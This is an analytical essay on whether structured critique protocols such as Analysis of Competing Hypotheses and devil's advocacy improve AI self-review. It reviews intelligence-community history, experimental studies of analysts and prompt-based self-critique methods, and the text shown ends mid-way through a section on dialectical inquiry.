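# Whether structured critique protocols make AI self-review more reliable

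## What a critique protocol is and what "more reliable" means

A structured critique protocol is a fixed set of steps or questions that a reviewer must follow when examining a judgment or a draft. Intelligence agencies made such protocols part of analysts' training in the 2000s. More recently, people who work with large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) have begun to write these protocols into prompts, so that a model examines its own output before anyone relies on it.

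Suppose a manager asks a model whether new software made a customer support team faster. The model drafts this answer: "Yes. Average reply time fell from 50 minutes to 40 after the software arrived in March, so the software cut reply times by 20 percent."

The simplest review is the instruction "check your work". A model might respond by redoing the arithmetic, confirming that a fall from 50 to 40 is indeed 20 percent, and returning the answer unchanged. A five-question protocol leads somewhere else:

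1. What does the conclusion rest on? A single before-and-after comparison.
2. What else could explain the same facts? Fewer customers may have written in after March, or the team may have hired people.
3. What would the manager expect to see if the conclusion were false? Teams without the software would have sped up as well.
4. How often do purchases like this one produce gains of this size? The draft never considers it.
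5. Which missing fact would do most to change the answer? The number of messages the team received each month.

The revised answer reads: "Reply times fell by 20 percent after the software arrived, but these figures cannot show that the software was the cause."

Most readers will prefer the revision, and on the evidence given they are right, because the draft claimed more than its figures could support. But if the software did cause the whole fall, the draft's "yes" was true, and the review replaced it with a vaguer answer while looking more rigorous. Without knowing the right answer, nobody can tell from the text of the critique whether this happened.

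### Draft, critique, revision

Self-review, in which a model examines its own output and may then revise it, has three steps. The model first writes a draft. It then receives the draft back with an instruction to criticise it, and writes a critique. Finally, it receives both the draft and the critique, and writes a revision. Some systems repeat the process several times, and some combine all three steps in a single prompt.

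A protocol changes the critique step. A fair test therefore keeps the draft and the revision instruction the same, replaces "check your work" with the protocol, and compares the results. The two critiques should also be about the same length, because a protocol of five questions produces a longer critique than a single instruction, and the extra length might help by itself.

Each step can fail separately. The critique can miss an error, or find one that the revision then fails to fix. It can also object to something correct, which the revision then changes. Because the same model drafts and reviews, a fact it didn't know while drafting is usually still missing when it reviews. Researchers use the term intrinsic self-correction for self-review with no new information (no test result, reference answer or second reviewer), and early experiments on it were discouraging.

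Small details of wording can matter too. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system in which several model "analysts" look for the causes of faults in heavy-vehicle software. Each one must enter at least one piece of evidence against its own explanation or state explicitly that it found none. Without the second option, a model with a sound explanation would still have to come up with an objection.

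### How the techniques became standard

Many of the protocols that people now give to models come from intelligence work, where they are called structured analytic techniques (SATs). Analysts learn these step-by-step methods to make their reasoning explicit and reduce bias. *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (National Research Council, 2011) traces them to the writings of Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who published *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* in 1999, and notes that former intelligence officers devised most of them. The best known is Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which scores each piece of evidence against each rival explanation. Others have analysts list and question their key assumptions, argue against the prevailing view, or write out several alternative futures.

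For some years these techniques were optional. Critics then partly blamed analysts' reasoning for the intelligence failures before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, which went ahead on a mistaken judgment that Iraq had active weapons of mass destruction programmes. In the Iraq case, the agencies already had formal mechanisms for challenging assumptions but had not used them. The Los Angeles Times article *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* reported that by July 2004 John McLaughlin, a senior CIA official, was telling reporters that every National Intelligence Estimate (the agencies' most authoritative joint product) now went through a "devil's advocate" analysis before publication.

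Congress wrote the idea into law that year in the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Section 1017 requires the Director of National Intelligence to make sure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", also known as red-team analysis, "as appropriate". Section 1019 requires someone to check that finished products meet "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft". Neither section names a technique, although some later accounts say the Act mandated SATs.

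In 2007 the Director's office issued analytic standards that included alternative analysis. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, followed with a handbook of basic SATs, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), and built its introductory analyst courses around these techniques. It was a companion to a CIA handbook with nearly the same title, which is usually cited in its March 2009 version. The introduction to the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents the techniques as help with incomplete information and "the inherent limitations of the human mind".

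### Face validity

The agencies adopted the techniques on face validity, meaning that they looked as if they should work, and not on evidence that they made analysts more accurate. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, his co-author on the standard SAT handbook, wrote that a technique has face validity if it targets a proven weakness in human thinking and appears to succeed against it. For example, people tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, so a matrix that makes them look at every hypothesis seems an obvious remedy.

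In a December 2009 talk to the National Academy of Sciences, which the intelligence-studies blog Sources and Methods excerpted in *Heuer* (2010), Heuer said that the techniques had so far been tested only through the experience of using them, and that this was "not adequate". He also doubted that accuracy tests would get far, because many intelligence questions never receive a clear answer, and even for those that do, such as elections, the judgments are probabilistic. He added that the techniques work best in groups, which are hard to experiment on, and that analysts trust their own experience over research anyway. The blogger, who taught at Mercyhurst, disagreed, replying that researchers such as Philip Tetlock were already measuring the accuracy of political forecasts and that a testing programme would cost a trivial share of a 75-billion-dollar budget.

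The National Research Council's committee took a view closer to the blogger's. Face validity concerns only whether a method is plausible, but the committee wanted every method judged both on its plausibility, given basic science, and on its performance in conditions close to those analysts face.

### RAND's reading of 63 products

Some years later RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, tried a modest evaluation. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (dated 2016 by RAND), Artner, Girven and Bruce read 63 finished intelligence products: 29 CIA assessments, 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council (which writes for all the agencies jointly), and 20 CIA and DIA documents on four selected issues.

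Eighteen of the 63 used a structured analytic technique (6 of the CIA assessments, 4 of the Council's papers and 8 of the mixed batch). This count is generous, because two of the Council's four had only a box or an appendix on scenarios or indicators. Excluding them leaves 16. That is not many after a decade of official encouragement, although analysts may have used techniques early in a project without writing them up.

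The reviewers liked what structured analytic techniques (SATs) added. Papers without SATs tended to project current trends forward and give one outcome, while papers with them covered a broader range of outcomes, separated assumptions from judgments more clearly and had logic that was easier to follow. The papers with SATs did better most clearly on the official standard for including alternative analysis.

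That last result is close to circular, because alternative scenarios were the most common SAT in the sample, and a paper built around alternative scenarios will contain alternatives. The comparison is also weak because analysts or their managers chose which papers used a SAT, so the papers may already have differed in topic, time and analysts' skill. The reviewers usually knew which papers had used a SAT, because they were looking for that.

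Most importantly, Artner and colleagues did not examine accuracy, as they acknowledge. To do so, they would have needed to know how each situation turned out and to account for some questions being much easier than others. The range of outcomes a paper considers does not measure its accuracy. A paper that sets out four possible futures is more likely to mention the one that happens than a paper that makes a single forecast, but unless it attaches probabilities, nobody can tell whether its readers were better informed. One paper in the sample explored how a damaging event might come about and, in keeping with its method, gave no likelihood, so it cannot be scored, though it may have been an excellent warning. Artner and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of how the agencies might evaluate SATs, and they call for controlled experiments to follow.

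### From self-critique to SATs as prompts

Self-critique in language models developed separately. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own response against a written principle and rewrites it, and is then trained on the rewrites. Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, requires no training. One model drafts, comments on its draft and revises, as many times as the user likes. Both methods have dated, but the loop they popularised is now widely used. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI in investigations that use public sources, draws from several separate studies the principle that model outputs are drafts for structured revision.

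Practitioners have since combined the two traditions. In *LLM SATs FTW*, a talk to security professionals, Scott Roberts (2025) says that SATs are hard to learn, work best in teams and take too long, and proposes that a model do the work. Roberts built three small applications. For ACH, the test question was who planted the XZ backdoor, malicious code hidden in a widely used software library. One set of calls to the model lists hypotheses, another lists evidence for and against each, and a third scores them. A person then reviews the resulting spreadsheet, so this is not self-review.

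The slides report no accuracy test, and one of the outputs shows why one is needed. Roberts ran the key assumptions check on a report about North Korean IT workers and their involvement in cybercrime. One of the "assumptions" it listed was that North Korean IT workers are involved in cybercrime, which only restates the report's subject. The output is formatted as an assumptions check but does little to examine the report's assumptions.

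Some work on AI also justifies critique protocols by their face validity. *FVDebug* (2025), which describes a system that uses a language model to debug chip designs, has the model argue both for and against each suspected fault. Its reasons for the prompt include "overcoming confirmation bias" and a resemblance to how expert engineers think. The prompt may well help, but Heuer and Pherson made this argument about people, and applying it to a model also requires assuming that the model's errors have the same causes as a person's.

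### Five meanings of "more reliable"

People who say a protocol makes reviews more reliable may mean that the reviewer finds more errors. But a reviewer who objects to everything finds every error, so the number of errors found means little without the number of false alarms, which are objections to things that were correct. Signal detection theory, which the National Research Council recommends to analysts, separates how well a reviewer understands the material from how readily the reviewer objects. A protocol could change either, but only better understanding is a clear gain.

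Final accuracy is a further matter, because an objection does nothing until someone acts on it. Take 100 draft answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and two reviews with invented figures:

| | "Check your work" | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 6 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Right answers flagged | 2 of 70 | 25 of 70 |
| Wrong answers made right | 4 | 9 |
| Right answers made wrong | 1 | 10 |
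| Right answers at the end | 73 | 69 |

The protocol finds more than three times as many errors and fixes more than twice as many, and the answers end up worse than if nobody had reviewed them. The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that a review makes right, here 9 in 30, or 30 percent. The break rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong, here 10 in 70, or about 14 percent. If a share *a* of the drafts is right to begin with, accuracy changes by

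(1 − *a*) × fix rate − *a* × break rate.

A review helps only if the fix rate is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the break rate, where *a* is the share of drafts that are already right. That factor is about 2.3 when 70 percent of drafts are right and 9 when 90 percent are, so a protocol that helps a weak model can harm a strong one even if neither rate changes.

Some judgments come as probabilities, and then calibration matters: of all the things a forecaster calls 80 percent likely, about 80 percent should happen. Calibration alone is cheap. Someone who gives the home team a 50 percent chance in every match is perfectly calibrated if home teams win half the time, and is no use to anyone. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 1 (it happened) or 0 (it did not). Lower is better. For two forecasts of 80 percent:

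- The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- The event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The average is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50 percent every time. (Some studies add the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every figure.) The score largely addresses Heuer's worry about probabilistic judgments, because although a single miss on an 80 percent forecast proves nothing, a few hundred forecasts are enough to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

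It also shows how the same critique can help one forecaster and hurt another. Suppose a review lowers every 90 percent forecast to 70 percent. For a forecaster whose 90 percent forecasts come true only 60 percent of the time, the expected score improves from 0.33 to 0.25. For one whose 90 percent forecasts come true 90 percent of the time, it worsens from 0.09 to 0.13.

Finally, "reliable" can mean consistent. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A fixed set of questions might make the answers vary less, which matters to anyone who will see only one run. But a consistent answer can still be wrong. If replies got faster because fewer customers wrote in after March, a model that credits the software in all ten of ten runs is consistently wrong.

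## Scoring evidence against rival hypotheses

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a useful technique to examine first because its scoring rule is explicit enough to compare with probability theory, and because researchers have tested it on working analysts.

### The procedure

ACH has eight steps, which Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, set out roughly as follows:

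1. List every possible hypothesis. No two of them should be able to be true at once.
2. List the relevant evidence, including assumptions and anything that ought to be there but is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Work along the rows, rating how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis.
4. Delete the rows that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart, and reconsider the ratings and the hypotheses.
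5. Add up the inconsistent ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least inconsistency is tentatively the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence turned out to be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, and why the alternatives fail.
8. List future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

Many versions use numerical ratings, from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to +2 (highly consistent). The tally in step 5 includes only the negative ratings. Some versions also adjust for credibility, so that an inconsistent report subtracts 1.4 points from a hypothesis's score if the report is highly credible and 0.7 if it is not.

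The matrix and the tally both come from Heuer's worry about confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. Working along a row, an analyst checks whether evidence that fits a favourite hypothesis fits the rivals equally well. The tally counts only inconsistencies because Heuer put more trust in facts that a hypothesis cannot easily accommodate than in facts that fit it, since those may fit many other hypotheses too.

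This echoes the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that observations can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. One black swan, for example, refutes the claim that all swans are white. But analysts seldom deal with universal claims like that. They ask whether a country is building a particular weapon, and hardly any single report could rule that out. Most of their evidence only makes a hypothesis more or less likely, so supporting evidence matters as well as contradicting evidence.

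### Where the scoring rule departs from Bayes' rule

Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, and five pieces of evidence. The ratings for A are {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} and those for B are {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}. ACH counts only the negative ratings, so A scores −2, B scores −1, and B ranks higher. This happens even though four of the five pieces of evidence fit A very well and only one fits B, slightly.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, uses all five. It takes each hypothesis's base rate (how often it is true in general), multiplies it by the probability of each piece of evidence if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. ACH ratings are not probabilities, so any conversion involves a choice. Here is one, with invented figures:

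| Evidence | Rating for A | Probability if A is true | Rating for B | Probability if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | +2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | +2 | 0.8 | +1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | +2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.4 |

If A has a base rate of 60 percent and B of 40 percent, and the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, then:

- A: 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 0.049
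- B: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.012

After rescaling, A has a probability of about 80 percent. ACH and Bayes' rule rank the two hypotheses in opposite orders.

The rule that ignores positive ratings causes the difference. If the base rates stay the same and only the fifth piece of evidence is counted, A gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and B gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. B then leads, as it does under ACH, with a probability of 57 percent. With all five pieces counted, A wins. The unequal base rates are not responsible, because A would still have a probability of 73 percent if both base rates were 50 percent.

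Base rates can also change the answer. If A's base rate were only 20 percent, B would be more likely, at 59 percent, even after counting all five pieces of evidence. ACH would also rank B first, but only by luck. No step of the procedure takes base rates into account, so it gives scores of −2 and −1 whether A is common or rare.

Deleting undiagnostic rows does less damage in principle. A row that fits every hypothesis equally well lowers each hypothesis's score by the same amount, or not at all, so removing it doesn't change the ranking. But analysts must judge for themselves which rows are undiagnostic, and there is little official guidance on how to do so.

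Analysts must also decide how inconsistent evidence must be with a hypothesis to score −2 rather than −1. Analysts who agree about the evidence can reach different conclusions just because they use the scale differently. Suppose five weak pieces of evidence count against hypothesis A and three stronger ones count against hypothesis B. Three analysts all rate each weak piece −1, giving A a total of −5. The first uses −2 freely and gives it to all three stronger pieces, so B totals −6 and the analyst prefers A. The second reserves −2 for near-contradictions and rates all three −1, so B totals −3 and the analyst prefers B. The third rates two of them −2 and one −1, so the hypotheses tie at −5.

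### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Dhami, Mandel and their collaborators tested ACH on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day ACH course from the organisation's own trainers and then had to use the method. The other half, the control group, took the course only after the experiment. During the experiment, their instructions were to consider how likely each hypothesis was, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why the alternatives failed. The experiment therefore compared ACH with light guidance, which is a fairer test than comparing it with no guidance.

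The task concerned a man captured in an imaginary region with four tribes. The analysts learned how large each tribe was, how common 12 features were in each (such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language), and which of the features the man had. A truth serum guaranteed that his answers were true. From these numbers, the researchers could calculate the correct probability that he belonged to each tribe, assuming the features are independent within a tribe.

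The same figures also show what happens to someone who weighs the 12 features perfectly but ignores the size of the tribes, and to someone who applies ACH's scoring rule to the letter:

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability ignoring tribe size | Correct probability | ACH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% | −7 |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% | −7 |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% | −7 |
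| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% | −9 |

The ACH scores assume that the analyst gives a tribe −1 when fewer than half its members match the man on a feature, and −2 when a tenth or fewer do. Three tribes tie for first, and Dengo, which is really the second most likely, comes last. The result also depends on which rows the analyst deletes. Deleting those on clothing and skin colour as undiagnostic gives a four-way tie, while deleting those on employment and social status gives the right answer, Conda.

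The analysts' own results are below. Some totals are smaller because the researchers could not score every control analyst's notes on every measure.

| | ACH | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
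| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Gave two or more tribes the same rank | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |

ACH made the analysts more thorough. More of them covered all the evidence, and many more thought about which parts mattered. The ACH group's ratings of each feature's usefulness also tracked its real value far more closely, with an average correlation of 0.68, against 0.17 in the control group.

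None of this made the answers more accurate. About a third of each group chose the right tribe, compared with the quarter expected from blind guessing. The average gap between an analyst's probability for a tribe and the correct probability was slightly larger with ACH. Random numbers would have given an average gap of 0.33. The difference between the groups may be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.02 in ACH's favour to 0.11 against it. Given that range, there is little reason to think the experiment missed a substantial benefit because it was too small.

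The ACH users who best understood which evidence was useful were no more accurate than other ACH users, although better understanding did go with greater accuracy in the control group. The researchers speculate that ACH directs people's attention to one piece of evidence at a time and then gives them a poor rule for combining the pieces. This matters for prompt design because it means a protocol can improve the intermediate work without improving the result.

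Coherence, meaning how well the probabilities obeyed the laws of probability, was poor in both groups. The four tribes covered every possibility, so the analysts' probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to far more. ACH users had higher totals, though this difference too may be due to chance. When the researchers rescaled each analyst's probabilities to add up to 1, the gap in accuracy between the groups almost disappeared.

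The clearest harm was that only three ACH users used base rates, while thirteen control analysts did so without prompting. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. ACH has no step for base rates, and people working through a list of steps may assume the list is complete. This did not reduce the ACH group's correct answers overall, perhaps because so few people in either group combined the numbers properly.

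### How analysts depart from the steps

The analysts in the ACH group did not follow the whole procedure, although they had just learned it and had the instructions in front of them. Only 5 of the 25 counted just the inconsistent evidence, as step 5 requires. Nineteen added consistent and inconsistent evidence together, and one counted only consistent evidence. Eleven redrew the matrix with the evidence ordered by how diagnostic it was. Ten skipped the sensitivity check, and seven named no future event that would bear on their conclusion.

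The other 18 listed 68 events in total. Of these, 22 would have confirmed the analyst's conclusion, 19 would have counted against it, and 27 could have gone either way, even though ACH is supposed to turn analysts' attention to what would prove them wrong.

Other groups behave similarly. Dhami and colleagues cite an earlier study in which army intelligence officers resisted ACH even after training and repeated instructions to use it. They also point out that the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook changes the method by having analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, from 0 to 4, and add up all the scores. When Maegherman and colleagues taught ACH to law students, only about a third reported using the matrix. Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, describes a survey of 80 analysts at one US agency in which one in three said they never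 used structured techniques. Training, but not time pressure, predicted who used them.

Most analysts in the UK experiment dropped the ACH step that discards information. Dhami and colleagues regard the analysts' own strategy of weighing evidence on both sides as more sophisticated than the official rule, and the small calculations above support this view. Still, the analysts had only half a day's training, and they might have done better if they had followed every step.

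Defenders of ACH can also object that the task was artificial, since real intelligence problems rarely come with a complete list of hypotheses and exact percentages. The researchers answer that ACH should work better on a tidy problem than on a messy one, so a failure here is a bad sign. I would not give that answer much weight.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is meant to help when there is more evidence than anyone can hold in mind, and an experiment with 12 features on a sheet of paper hardly tests that. The right answer also depended on base rates, which ACH does not use. Experiments with more evidence, or with vaguer evidence, are therefore important.

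### Bias, memory and vaguer evidence

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, used a larger body of evidence and measured confirmation bias directly. (Later papers usually cite the 2008 journal version, whose first author is Paul Lehner.) They gave 24 employees of a research company 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa, in four rounds of 15. After each round, the participants divided 100 points among three possible explanations: a crewman rammed the powder bags too hard, friction caused a spark, or a gun captain planted a device. Twelve participants used ACH and rated the evidence as they read it, while the other twelve rated it only at the end.

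If people favour evidence for what they already believe, then those who gave an explanation many points after one round should rate the next round's evidence as more favourable to it. They did. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that could easily be chance. But the results varied with experience:

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as an analyst | 0.19 | 0.77 |
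| Experience as an analyst | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The drop among people without experience is the best evidence that ACH reduces confirmation bias. It comes from 12 people, seven who used ACH and five who did not, and the statistical test treated each person's nine measurements as independent, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Experienced analysts, the people ACH is meant for, showed no sign of a benefit.

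ACH also did not make people more willing to change their minds. Cheikes and colleagues arranged the evidence so that friction would end up as the strongest explanation, but both groups gave ramming the most points at the end. It is unclear whether this was a mistake, because the participants did not always agree with the researchers about what the evidence showed. Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so the experiment cannot measure accuracy.

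Martha Whitesmith's 2016 experiment, reported in *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020), used a task closer to the failure that made these techniques standard. Participants worked on a disguised version of the intelligence about Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons, and the ACH group used the form of the method that the UK government was then teaching its intelligence staff. ACH had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on serial position effects, in which the order of the information changes the judgment. However, the experiment had only 46 participants, 7 from UK intelligence and 39 from King's College London, and a study of that size would miss a medium-sized effect more often than not.

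The matrix might still be useful without the scoring rule. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested this on 161 university students and staff. Everyone saw the same hypotheses and ready-made ratings in one of three layouts: the ACH matrix, a matrix turned on its side (hypotheses in rows, evidence in columns), or plain text. The researchers designed one problem so that people would choose one hypothesis if they counted only supporting evidence and the other if they gave weight to opposing evidence.

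When people read the evidence as plain text or in a standard ACH matrix, more of them chose the hypothesis that supporting evidence alone would favour than chose the other. When the matrix was turned on its side, so that each hypothesis had its own row, most chose the other hypothesis. Perhaps reading along a row makes it easier to take in everything about one hypothesis before moving on to the next, though the result needs replication. The layout did not affect whether people noticed that some evidence was more credible.

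A second study in the same paper casts doubt on whether analysts need this remedy. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, 66 percent weighed evidence on both sides, 19 percent relied on supporting evidence, and 15 percent relied on opposing evidence, as ACH recommends. Those who weighed both sides were also the most sensitive to the credibility of the evidence. When it changed, 98 percent of them changed their answer, compared with 33 percent of those who relied on opposing evidence. But the study gave participants the ratings, so it could not detect bias in how people rate evidence, which is where Cheikes and colleagues had found it.

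The largest of these experiments used vaguer evidence. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases had a background check, worded as "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with NATO-style reliability grades. The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers tested coherence. Before the cases, each participant said what probability they took each phrase and grade to mean, so the researchers could apply Bayes' rule to that person's own reading of the evidence.

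On most measures, ACH made no difference. Participants in both groups gave the two hypotheses probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent. Their final choice matched the hypothesis they had rated more likely in about 74 percent of cases. Their probabilities favored the same hypothesis as Bayes' rule, applied to their own reading of the evidence, in only about 65 percent of cases. Both groups' probabilities were also much too close to 50 percent.

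The six cases also allow a check on whether fixed steps make judgments more consistent. They formed three pairs, with "gang member" and "street artist" swapped within each pair, so a consistent person would give mirror-image answers. On average, the answers within a pair differed by 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without it. The difference is small and only borderline significant, but judgments were less consistent with ACH, which is supposed to reduce arbitrary variation. ACH requires extra ratings, and each is another judgment that can vary from one case to the next.

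ACH users also gave weight to evidence they considered worthless. When they judged an informant's claim to be no better than a coin toss, their ratings should have favoured neither hypothesis, but such evidence moved the ratings about a third as much as evidence they considered certain. Karvetski and Mandel did not measure this in the control group, so ACH may not be the cause.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, even more so when the overlap was made more obvious. An ACH matrix has a row for each clue but nowhere to record that two rows contain the same information.

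### The case for ACH

The favourable evidence begins with Robert Folker, a US Air Force master sergeant who tested structured methods on military intelligence analysts in 2000. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Folker concluded that intelligence analysis would benefit from a more structured approach. But Cheikes and colleagues report that analysts using ACH did better on only one of Folker's two problems, and that each problem had fewer than 20 pieces of evidence.

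Coulthart's dissertation is more positive. It draws on a systematic review of research on 12 core techniques, which Coulthart later published as an article in 2017, and finds moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Critics reply that the studies of ACH available at the time were small, often lacked a proper control group and almost never measured accuracy. The dissertation also concludes that weighing the evidence appeared to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which counts against ACH's scoring rule. An experiment with 21 graduate students supported that conclusion.

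Looser techniques may do better. One team built a web application for a flexible method called TRACE and compared it with unaided reasoning and with a technique that has a fixed order of steps. TRACE produced the best reasoning of the three, but the study measured the quality of the reasoning rather than the accuracy of the conclusions. The fixed technique, unlike ACH, also had no matrix and counted supporting evidence, so the result supports flexibility in general but is weak evidence about ACH. In a smaller study, which Dhami and colleagues summarise, 20 students used either ACH or a version that added questions about the premises behind each argument. The added questions led to fuller coverage and more explicit assumptions, but it is unclear whether they improved accuracy.

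Structured techniques can also be defended without claiming that they improve accuracy. Heuer and Pherson, in passages reproduced in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), value them because they make an analyst's thinking "more open and available for review and critique". Colleagues can find the exact cell in a matrix where they disagree. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, similarly argues that the techniques make analysts spell out their reasoning and examine alternatives systematically. RAND lists transparency among the techniques' aims, along with rigour and fewer intelligence failures.

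Transparency is a reasonable goal, and none of the experiments tested whether readers of a matrix catch more mistakes. But a matrix is only transparent if it shows how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the UK experiment, 9 of the 25 ACH users drew conclusions that did not match their own matrix, so a reader who took the matrix as the explanation would be wrong about more than a third of the reports. A careful reader could notice the mismatch and ask about it. Official guidance also treats accuracy as important. The CIA's primer calls ACH highly effective for large amounts of data, but cites no evidence.

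A reader of a critical review of the ACH experiments, commenting on the web annotation site Hypothesis (2024), suggests an interpretation of the null results that is more favorable to ACH. Heuer's warnings about confirmation bias have circulated among analysts for decades, so perhaps analysts already guard against it and the matrix adds little. That would fit the finding that ACH helped only people without experience. It would also mean that the useful part of ACH is an idea people can learn without filling in a matrix.

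### What this predicts for prompts

In the customer support example, a manager wants to know whether new software cut reply times. Given an ACH prompt, a model reviewing its draft would fill in a matrix with a column for each explanation (the software, fewer messages, extra staff) and a row for each fact in the manager's question.

This should lead the model to consider more of the evidence, as it did for the analysts. A model whose draft mentioned only the before-and-after comparison would have to address everything else the manager supplied. The gain should be largest when the draft overlooked something, and close to zero when it had already used all the facts.

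The conclusion should not become more accurate on average, and it may become less accurate where the scoring rule discards information that matters. If software of this kind rarely produces gains of 20 percent, the matrix has no place for that base rate. If teams that received the software sped up and similar teams without it did not, that is strong evidence for the software, but the rule does not count it in the software's favor.

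The harm could be greater for a model than for the analysts. Twenty of the 25 ACH users did not follow the scoring rule, which reduced its effect, but a model that follows instructions more faithfully would apply it in full. A prompt that keeps the matrix but has the model start with a base rate and count evidence for and against each hypothesis should therefore do better than one that copies ACH exactly.

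## Assigning someone to disagree

An ACH matrix relies on the analyst to take rival explanations seriously. Devil's advocacy assigns one member of a group to argue against the favoured view, whatever that person believes. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which from 1587 had someone argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent.

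The technique could help in several ways. The advocate may raise counterarguments that others missed or kept to themselves. Disagreeing also becomes safer, because everyone knows that the advocate is only doing a job. And having to answer objections keeps the group from settling the matter too quickly.

In the customer support example, suppose a team is about to conclude that the new software cut reply times. A devil's advocate would object that the figures cover only one team and that fewer customers may have written in. Authentic dissent would come from a colleague who has looked at the message counts and really thinks the software did nothing. In a third method, dialectical inquiry, the opponent must also argue for a full rival plan. They might argue that reply times fell because fewer customers wrote in, so the company should cancel the software and hire extra staff for busy months. The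 management researcher Richard Cosier sees the requirement to specify an alternative as the fundamental difference between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy.

### Decision quality

Research on these methods began in 1969. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies over the following fifty years and finds that dialectical inquiry does better in case and field studies, mostly of practising managers, while devil's advocacy does better in experiments, mostly on students. The experiments deserve more weight on this point because a case study can seldom show what the same managers would have decided without the method.

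In a 1986 experiment, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups work on a business strategy case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus, in which the group talks until everyone agrees. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis also found that devil's advocacy worked better than unchallenged expert advice.

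Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, then examined where the advantage came from. Groups that used either conflict method produced better work than their members' individual average, but consensus groups did not. This is a low bar, since a group can beat its average member just by listening to its best one.

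It is less clear which conflict method is better. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the reverse in 25 groups, although their devil's advocacy groups took longer to produce a plan.

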